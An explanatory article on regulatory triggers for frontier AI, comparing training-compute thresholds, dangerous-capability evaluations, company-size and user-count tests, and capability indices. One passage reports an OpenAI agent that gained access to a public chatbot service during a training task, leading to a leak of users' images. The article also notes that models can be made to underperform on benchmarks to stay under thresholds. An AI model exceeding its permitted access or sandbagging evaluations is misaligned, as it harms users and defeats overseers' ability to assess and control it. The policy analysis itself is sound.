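# General-capability and domain-specific triggers in AI governance

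## What a regulatory trigger does

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international commitments that steer how organisations build and release artificial intelligence. Most AI software, such as spam filters, needs no special rules about catastrophe, so a law on engineered pandemics or crippling cyberattacks has to identify the few models or companies it concerns. It does this with a trigger, which is a test whose result makes a duty apply to a model or its developer.

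People disagree about what a regulatory trigger should measure. A general-capability trigger uses a proxy for a model's overall capability or size, such as the computation used to train it, the developer's revenue, or a score across a broad set of benchmarks. A domain-specific trigger measures one named dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. The European Union's 2024 AI Act starts from computation, while the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind start from named capabilities. California's 2025 law SB 53 selects developers by computation and revenue, then requires the larger ones to assess a list of catastrophic harms.

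### The parts of a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, sets out a simple decision rule: measure a quantity of interest, compare it with a fixed value, and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds that value. The working group calls the whole rule a threshold. Here, "trigger" means the test, such as how much computation training took, and "threshold" means the fixed value, such as 10^26 operations. The distinction is useful because a legislature can change a threshold by editing one number, while a new trigger requires measuring something else. The working group wants lawmakers to keep the power to change both.

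Older law has many such tests. In the working group's examples, a US business with under $500,000 in yearly revenue is exempt from certain recordkeeping duties, and the accessible parts of a children's product may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead. The lead rule limits the harmful substance directly, while the revenue rule uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the rule is about. Here that is roughly whether a business can handle the paperwork, which is harder to observe. Proxies make two kinds of error. In AI governance, a trigger produces a false positive when it catches a harmless model and a false negative when it misses a dangerous one.

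The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. This total is easy to confuse with speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, confuses the two by defining FLOPs as operations per second where the bills count the total. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) work through the arithmetic for one Nvidia A100 chip. At 312 trillion operations per second, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.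 A thousand such chips at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU law.

That figure applies to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, describes such a model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many kinds of downstream product. The language model underlying a chatbot clearly meets this definition, but a program that only analyzes chest X-rays does not, however much computation it took.

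Domain-specific triggers depend instead on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, one specified harmful thing. For example, an evaluator might give the model software with known flaws and count how many it finds, and a high enough score would trigger a duty. A developer can estimate training compute from a budget, but has to build the model before running the evaluation.

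### Capability, hazard and risk

Debates about triggers often conflate capability, hazard and risk. A model's ability to find and exploit flaws in hospital software is a capability. The model becomes a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm, when it runs somewhere an attacker can use it. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm would be in actual use. It depends on how many people want to attack hospitals, whether the hospitals have patched their systems, and whether the developer's safeguards stop the request. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one has strict access controls and anyone can download the other.

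EU law formally distinguishes between these ideas. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, cites the product-safety regulation, which defines risk as the probability that a hazard causes harm, combined with the severity of that harm. The AI Act's definition is nearly the same but leaves out the word "hazard". Neither definition mentions computation or capability.

A trigger that measures a dangerous capability is still a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that, in current practice, capability thresholds show that a harm is possible but often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are, that determine how probable it is. A compute trigger is a less direct proxy. Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute goes with lower loss (a technical measure of a model's prediction errors), lower loss with greater capability,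 and greater capability with greater risk. A compute trigger depends on all three of these loose correlations, while a good dangerous-capability evaluation depends only on the last.

Heim and Koessler think risk estimates would be a better basis for triggers than a count of operations, but much harder to produce. Such estimates depend on attackers, defences and likely uses, and much about these is unknown before release.

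### Four jobs

What a trigger must get right depends on what happens when it fires.

The lightest requirement a regulatory trigger can impose is that a developer notify an authority or file a report, so a false positive leads only to an unnecessary filing. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations.

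A trigger can also require developers to test their models, as the AI Act does for models above its compute threshold. Testing takes money and scarce expertise, but unlike a trigger's other functions, it helps show whether the trigger should have applied to the model.

A trigger can also require safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists three company policies that work this way: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each defines capability thresholds that call for stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. With this kind of trigger, errors reach customers, because a control against attackers can also obstruct a security engineer doing legitimate work.

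At its strongest, a regulatory trigger lets an authority block a model. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes options under which an agency or a court could prohibit deployment, for instance if an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards running. According to CSIS, the US government used a power of this kind on June 12, 2026, when it issued an export-control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

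One trigger may suit some of these jobs and not others. In an invented example, four of 200 models are dangerous, and a compute trigger catches 20 models, including three of the dangerous ones. It therefore produces 17 false positives and one false negative. If the trigger only requires a notification, 17 needless filings are a small burden for an early look at three dangerous models. A ban based on the same trigger would keep 17 harmless products off the market.

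Heim and Koessler argue that crude proxies should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that burdensome or final duties should require better proxies. They add that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

A developer also needs to know in time that a trigger applies. The California working group calls the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time", and points out that a developer can hardly adopt special practices for its training data if it learns only after release that the rule applied. The same is true of protecting a model from theft during training. These duties need a trigger that the developer can estimate in advance. Evaluation results come too late for them, but are available for a decision about release.

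For these reasons, many writers favor two-stage screening, in which an easy-to-apply general trigger selects models and a more demanding domain-specific test determines what must be done about each. Heim and Koessler recommend it, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an initial filter. The weakness is that the second stage tests only the models the first stage selects. In the invented example, it can clear the 17 harmless models but misses the dangerous one.

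### Why every proxy covers too much and too little

Better drafting can reduce these errors but cannot remove them. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, traces them to the nature of rules. A rule is a generalisation with a reason behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving, but age is only a rough guide to responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it allows some reckless adults to drive.

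Compute triggers can miss dangerous models, and they can also cover models that took enormous computation to train but pose little danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous capabilities in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. A trigger based on overall capability would miss such a system.

Schauer's contrast between two police officers suggests the difficulty with dropping the proxy and regulating "any dangerous model". One officer may ticket only drivers who exceed 55 miles an hour. The other is told to "ensure safe driving". The second officer can in principle get every case right, but drivers cannot know in advance what she will decide, and her mistakes are harder to detect. A law against dangerous models can likewise produce false positives and false negatives, but they arise when someone judges which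 models are dangerous rather than from the wording of the law.

Schauer also notes that one of the two errors may be easier to correct than the other. Exempting the guide dog seems to assert less authority than extending the sign to cover bears, though he warns that this depends on how one views official power. If the same is true for AI, a regulator will find it easier to release a harmless model from a duty than to impose that duty on a dangerous model below the threshold. Counting a first-stage filter's false negatives would therefore understate the problem they pose.

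A proxy makes errors, but it is certain, inexpensive and gives early notice. A developer can calculate its own training compute at little cost and know whether the rule applies. Few firms need to worry about the result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Because those runs are expensive, companies already estimate the compute beforehand. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides for a yearly review of its definitions, with a preference for tests that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.

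A compute threshold may provide less certainty than it appears to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes have no independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. Heim and Koessler argue that the companies renting out the chips could verify usage without seeing a developer's secrets, but until someone builds such a system, regulators must rely largely on the developer's word. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised the California group that any threshold will inevitably become obsolete and that ease of updating should be a core part of the design.

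Schauer thinks lawyers often overstate the case for certainty. He gives more weight to how rules allocate power, which seems the more useful way to think about AI. A numerical trigger leaves the decision about scope with the legislature, while an evaluation gives part of it to whoever designs and runs the test, at present often the developer. The California working group points to an earlier AI rule in New York that let the regulated companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Widespread "null compliance" followed, in which companies in effect found that the rule did not apply to them.

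The triggers below range from statutes to a company's own policy.

| Rule or proposal | What it measures | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of a general-purpose AI model | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Training compute; for further duties, also yearly revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; for larger firms, also a published safety framework and risk assessments |
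| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous capabilities | Capability levels that the company defines | Stronger security and deployment controls |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Training compute, plus AI revenue or research spending | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research and development | Tests for four named risks, public reports, independent evaluation |

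## Training compute as a trigger

The EU and California triggers both depend on a count of arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate this count from two facts about its model, but people outside the company often have to guess those facts.

### How to count the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, it multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which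 takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, which grow when the model handles very long texts.

Training compute is easy to estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure, but this is not an independent check because Epoch also started from the parameter count and dataset size.

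The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeek-V3 model has 671 billion parameters. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that each token passes through only part of the network, about 37 billion parameters. The formula needs this smaller number because the other parameters do no arithmetic on that token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. DeepSeek reported benchmark scores comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training compute Epoch roughly estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

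Many developers publish neither input. Epoch then estimates compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, as it did for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP). If it can't find those figures, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this last method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its benchmark scores, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold. Epoch lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and rates its estimates for only nine of them as high-precision. Even the best grade in Epoch AI's wider database means accuracy within a factor of three.

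These errors are a bigger problem for regulators and researchers than for developers, who know their own inputs. Because of them, an outsider who suspects that a company has not disclosed a model near the threshold usually cannot prove it.

### Heim and Koessler's case

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. They rely mainly on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and loss. They add that people use more capable models more widely and depend on them more, so capability also indicates how much damage a failure could do. They admit that capability does not always rise smoothly with compute. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones before further scaling restored the trend, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

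Capability appears to track training compute among the leading models of 2023 and 2024. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, notes that GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal capabilities and similar training compute. Epoch's estimates for the largest version of each that it lists range from 2.1 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch inferred the Claude figure from benchmark scores, and the Gemini figure partly from them, and estimates made this way will track capability even if the actual training compute does not.

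Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game. If a trigger depended on a benchmark score, a developer could make its model do badly on the test without removing the ability being tested. Cutting training compute, with the same architecture and algorithm, produces a weaker model. Developers can also estimate their compute before training begins.

The trigger also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures assume an hourly price that they call optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments. The protection for small developers weakens as hardware improves. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a $7 million run would cost about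 $3.5 million two years later.

Their claim that outsiders can check the count is less well supported so far. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates monitoring based on these records as feasible today. It also reports that software can tell AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested that software against a customer who disguises the work. A cloud company also sees only its own machines, so it would miss a run in a developer's own data centre and see only part of a run divided among several providers.

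Transformer argues that secret training runs are very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is persuasive for the largest runs but less so for a run just above the EU threshold, which might cost a few million dollars.

Heim and Koessler want later tests, not compute alone, to decide which mitigations a model needs. They therefore allow only a few precautions from the start, such as securing the model against theft, provided that the developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. They also think most AI law should not depend on compute at all, because bias in hiring software calls for rules about hiring, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

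### Hooker's and Ball's objections

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her position as being that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. She also objects that compute thresholds ignore what people can get out of a model after training, and she expects them to become obsolete quickly.

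Heim and Koessler accept much of this and cite Hooker when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But they argue that she pays too little attention to the threshold's purpose, since a loose correlation between compute and risk can be enough for a first filter. They also expect any breakdown in that correlation to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Heim and Koessler's answer does little about false negatives, which are dangerous models trained with too little compute to reach the testing stage. They look to other laws to cover these models, but describe that as only a partial solution. The prediction of gradual change has also become harder to defend. Within months of their paper, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning at length before responding, and Transformer was already discussing whether training compute would remain the main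 source of capability.

Dean Ball is more concerned with incentives. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he points out that compute is a cost, which companies try to reduce even without regulation. He contrasts this with US banking law, which treats banks differently by size. Banks may dislike the extra rules but still want to grow, whereas no AI developer wants to use more compute than it needs, and a compute trigger gives it another reason to use less.

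Ball cites several efficiency gains from early 2024. Cohere released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged existing open models into one that scored better than any of its components, without training anything from scratch. The Cohere model is weaker evidence, because a model with few parameters can still use a great deal of compute if its developer trains it on enough tokens. The Sakana result challenges compute triggers more directly, because the merger would count as almost no training compute under the formula above.

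Ball concludes that regulators have two bad options. If they raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, it covers only the biggest companies, which he says already test their models seriously, while smaller firms soon reach the same capability with less compute. If they leave the threshold near 10^26, falling costs eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight.

Heim and Koessler distinguish efficiency from evasion. Better algorithms weaken a threshold slowly and for all developers, whereas a developer that only cuts its own training compute to stay under the threshold gets a less capable model. Developers have also used their efficiency gains to support larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the compute used in the largest run has grown by a factor of about 4.6 a year. The incentive Ball describes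 is real, but it has not yet made leading developers train smaller models.

Transformer replies that without some filter, a rule about dangerous capabilities would require tests of every new model, which Google could afford but a start-up could not. The essay also rejects other filters, such as the number of users, which tracks capability less well than training compute and becomes known only after release.

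This is a good answer to anyone who wants to test every model, but Ball instead wants policymakers to adapt existing law, speed up voluntary technical standards, and develop good practices for testing. He would even allow reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, which puts him close to Heim and Koessler on notification. They disagree about whether crossing a compute threshold should oblige a company to do anything more than report.

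### How a fixed threshold drifts

Ball's point about smaller firms catching up depends on algorithmic efficiency, the improvement in training methods that lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, after t years it is the original amount divided by g^t. The table starts from a capability that requires exactly 10^25 FLOP today.

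| Years from now | FLOP needed if efficiency improves 3 times a year | FLOP needed if efficiency improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the slower rate and the chip prices Heim and Koessler assume, a training run that cost $7 million would cost about $260,000 three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. It would then use too little compute to meet the EU trigger.

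Nobody knows well how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. The top figure is hard to believe over any long period. Three years at that pace would reduce 10^25 FLOP to about 4.6 × 10^19, which a single A100 chip at full speed could perform in under two days. But even a factor of 3 per year is enough to undermine a threshold that a legislature revisits every few years.

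Regulators could lower the threshold at the same pace, but the rules would then cover many more models, and most of their developers would have nothing dangerous to report. In its 2025 report, Epoch counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it listed above 10^25.

Heim and Koessler add that efficiency sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because the same capability becomes less risky if defences improve. They also consider effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as the number of operations. For example, a model has four times the effective compute of GPT-4 if matching its performance with GPT-4's methods would have taken four times as many operations as GPT-4 used. They advise against using the measure in regulation for now, because researchers disagree about which performance measure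 should define it and a regulator would need to see the company's algorithmic secrets to check the result.

Growing training budgets, by contrast, put more models above a fixed threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25 FLOP, plus a few that probably were. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it thought were probably below it but could not rule out. Epoch counts each large training run once and ignores later variants, so the count would be higher under a law that treated every modified version as a new model.

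*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306 for the later date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the following months, and that the European Commission, which has the power to amend the threshold, had not committed to doing so.

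Raising the threshold only postpones the problem. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. Epoch's central projection was about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranged from about 10 if investment stalled to about 80 if it boomed. Epoch warned that the true totals could be higher, because it counted only models important enough to enter its database.

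A threshold can also move automatically. Kumar and Manning find that if a rule covers only models close to the largest training run so far, the number it covers stays almost constant, at a median of 14 to 16 a year. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But a model can leave the rule's scope without becoming any safer, because someone else has trained a larger one. If the rule covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, today's largest model falls out of scope in about eighteen months.

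*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and co-authors to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The higher threshold would exclude many models that are no longer at the frontier. DeepSeek-V3's training compute, now a factor of three below the threshold, would be a factor of thirty below it.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what the regulator wants to find. A regulator looking for the first appearance of a dangerous capability should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Transformer recommends testing the newest generation of models and raising the threshold if nothing alarming turns up. A regulator trying to keep track of a dangerous capability that already exists has to lower the threshold as the capability spreads to cheaper models and smaller companies, a problem Transformer explicitly sets aside.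 No single threshold can serve both purposes, and most of the argument about "updating" thresholds is about which purpose matters more.

### What the count leaves out

Even an accurate and current threshold misses capability that developers and users add outside the main training run.

The largest omission is inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A user can have a model reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari finds that the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary regime all attach duties to training compute and none to inference. In his illustration, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when it can sample and reason repeatedly. He offers no measurement for that hundredfold reduction, so it is better read as an illustration of the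 mechanism than as an estimate of its size.

The mechanism worries people because inference takes so little compute compared with training. Generating a token doesn't involve updating the model, so it takes only about two operations per active parameter, or about 7.4 × 10^10 for DeepSeek-V3. A thousand attempts at one problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would take about 7.4 × 10^17 operations, which is less than a millionth of the model's training compute. A user with one important problem can therefore use far more inference compute than an ordinary chatbot conversation does. Whether the extra attempts help depends on the task. They help most when the user can easily recognise a correct answer, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

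Barnett points out that if dangerous results need very large amounts of inference, only big computing clusters could deliver them, and governments could watch those clusters. Transformer suggests adding inference compute to the threshold. That would be awkward because, before release, a developer knows its training compute but not how much inference customers will use.

Another difficulty is whether to count the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Pretraining is the long initial run on text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software adjusts it toward the attempts that succeed. The EU Act's recitals count all computation used to improve a model before release, including this stage. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone. They argued that the scaling laws describe pretraining, that later stages usually added only about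 1% to the total, and that many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model.

The 1% figure dates from before the reasoning models, which depend much more on reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. Its total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but it would appear to be below the threshold if it reported only pretraining. Outsiders would struggle to notice the omission. Epoch, for example, gives no compute estimate for o1 or its successor o3, and says only that both probably exceeded 10^25.

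Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, can also add a lot of capability with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Even a 5-fold gain would make a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with about 1.6 × 10^25. They argue that the ranking of models should change little, because developers of larger models use the same techniques. This argument is more useful to a regulator who wants to find the most capable models than to one worried about a fixed level of danger, since a model can reach that level without moving up the ranking.

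Distillation uses the outputs of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". In a hypothetical example, Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and a developer uses another 4.8 × 10^22 to train an 8-billion-parameter student on them. Even if the rule counts the compute used to generate the text, the total is about 8.6 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. That total excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training that gave the teacher the capabilities being copied.

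According to Ansari's summary, Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to produce a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning, extra inference, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a small trained model into a larger one. Ansari also describes a paper in which Pistillo and several co-authors are more favourable to compute thresholds but want capability evaluations and monitoring after release to accompany them.

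Most of these methods need an earlier model to build on, and if that model was large, the compute trigger may already have applied to it. Tests on the earlier model can then give a regulator early evidence of what models built from it might be able to do. This evidence is of limited use once the developer has published the earlier model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune or distil the model without telling the developer or the regulator.

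## Company size, reach and broad capability scores as triggers

A developer can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute, so some lawmakers and researchers want to measure the developer's size, the model's number of users, or its performance across many tasks instead.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into four kinds, which concern the developer (its number of employees, for example), cost (training compute), the model (benchmark results) and impact (the number of commercial users). Its working group also asks when each value becomes known, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. For the proxies other than compute, the answers are roughly these:

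| Proxy | When the developer knows it | Who can check it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Before training, from last year's accounts | Auditors and tax authorities | Split the business, or delay selling |
| Spending on AI research | Before training, from accounts and budgets | Auditors, if the law defines "AI research" | Relabel costs, or use a partner's computers |
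| Number of users | After release | Mostly the developer itself | Sell through other companies |
| Score across many benchmarks | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Make the model underperform |
| Prediction error on unseen text | During training | Anyone with the model and the test text | Improve the model by other means |

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, later proposed an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), they argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers based on the characteristics of the company rather than those of any single model. They suggest using a company's yearly spending on AI research and development as the trigger, with $1 billion as a possible threshold.

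Supporters of triggers based on company spending argue that a model is hard to regulate because its developer keeps modifying it, combines it with other models, and can make it more capable by letting it reason for longer. Many of the dangers also depend on the company's conduct, including how well it protects its models from theft and what it does with unreleased models. A spending threshold would exempt start-ups and apply to firms that can afford lawyers and security staff.

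*Frontier AI Auditing* reaches a similar view of what inspectors should examine. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. It recommends that auditors examine a company's software, computing hardware and governance together, partly because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan are both among the paper's many contributors, so it is not independent support for their view.

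These arguments are more useful for deciding what a law should regulate than for deciding which companies it should cover. A law could cover a company because it trained one very large model, then impose duties concerning the company's security, internal use of AI and treatment of whistleblowers. Anyone who accepts Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for company-wide duties can still prefer a trigger based on models.

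The California working group doubts that generic developer-level thresholds suit today's AI industry. Ordinary measures of size, such as headcount, do not indicate who builds the most capable models. Three invented companies illustrate the problem. A supermarket chain has $80 billion in revenue and trains a small model to predict demand. A laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and has nothing to sell yet. A firm of forty people spends $5 million adapting a powerful model that someone else published. A revenue threshold of $500 million would cover only the supermarket, a $1 billion threshold for AI research spending would cover only the laboratory, and neither would cover the firm of forty.

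The working group's objection is therefore much stronger against total revenue than against the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, but their test is harder to apply. Company accounts record total research spending, but a large technology firm may use the same engineers and chips to train models, run a search engine and serve customers. The law would have to specify how to divide those costs. It would also have to count affiliated companies together, or a developer could spread its spending among subsidiaries.

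Ball's earlier comparison with banks, which keep growing despite the extra rules, supports using revenue as the trigger. Companies want to cut research spending because, like compute, it is a cost, but every company wants more revenue, so a revenue trigger distorts behaviour less. However, it can take effect years after a well-funded laboratory has built something dangerous. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal addresses this by allowing either AI revenue or research spending to meet the company-size part of its test.

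Company-size triggers give early notice, since a developer can check last year's accounts against the threshold before it starts the next training run. Like compute triggers, they miss more developers as capable models become cheaper to build.

### Counting users

The number of users or business customers measures exposure, or how many people a failure could affect. If a chatbot's flaw harms one user in 100,000, it harms ten people when the chatbot has a million users and a thousand when it has a hundred million. Reach is a sensible trigger for such harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks auditors should cover, and a mediocre model with a very large audience could cause both on a large scale. The EU AI Act includes the number of registered business users among the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk.

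Reach is a poor guide to what one user could do with a model. A larger audience makes it more likely that somebody will try to build a weapon, but it doesn't make the model better at helping them. A model with no customers can also do damage, and a trigger based on user count would not cover it. For example, the Greek outlet Infocom, relaying a report by TechCrunch, describes an OpenAI agent that gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, which led to a leak of users' images.

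User numbers are also hard to measure. A developer that sells access to other businesses may not know how many people use those businesses' products. If it publishes the model's parameters, it can count downloads, but a download might come from a single hobbyist or from a company with a million customers.

### Composite indices

Single benchmarks make bad long-term thresholds because models eventually get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines results from many benchmarks to get around this. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a curve:

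expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three from the table of known results. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 about 73%, and one at 160 about 88%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if results from enough other models link the tests.

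The resulting number has no natural unit or zero. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this kind of problem to measuring temperature in Celsius, where 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because zero does not mean an absence of heat. The post adds that a benchmark score of zero rarely means complete inability.

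A fixed legal threshold can work even if the capability scale is arbitrary, because it only requires ranking models, but a limit on the speed of progress cannot. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. On Epoch's scale, going from 130 to 150 is a 15% rise. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same progress would be a 67% rise.

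Revisions to the index can change which models a fixed threshold covers. Epoch re-estimates scores as results arrive, and it scored OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. A legal threshold of 142.5 would have exempted o1 and then covered it, though the model hadn't changed. A legislature could tie the threshold to one edition, but its benchmarks would gradually become too easy to distinguish the best models.

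Any such test must also specify how much computation the model may use to answer. In *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), an episode of the podcast No Priors, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticises the usual benchmark tables because they ignore how long each model may run before answering. A developer near a legal threshold would have reason to choose a short time limit to keep its model's score down.

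### Task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the success rate on that curve is 50%. If a model completed 90% of fifteen-minute tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and about 20% of day-long tasks, its horizon would be four hours.

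A time horizon is measured in hours, which are a real unit, and legislators can picture a model that does a day's work by itself. But the measure only requires the model to succeed half the time, which is far from reliable, and a long horizon in software may not carry over to laboratory work.

The larger problem is that the best models have nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. METR reported in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A legal threshold of eight hours would be measurable, but leading models have already passed it. A threshold of forty hours would need new tasks and a lot of labour. If three people each attempted fifty 40-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 6,000 hours of work. Corrections can also change the results. A fix to METR's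 method in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, enough to turn a ten-hour horizon into an eight-hour one.
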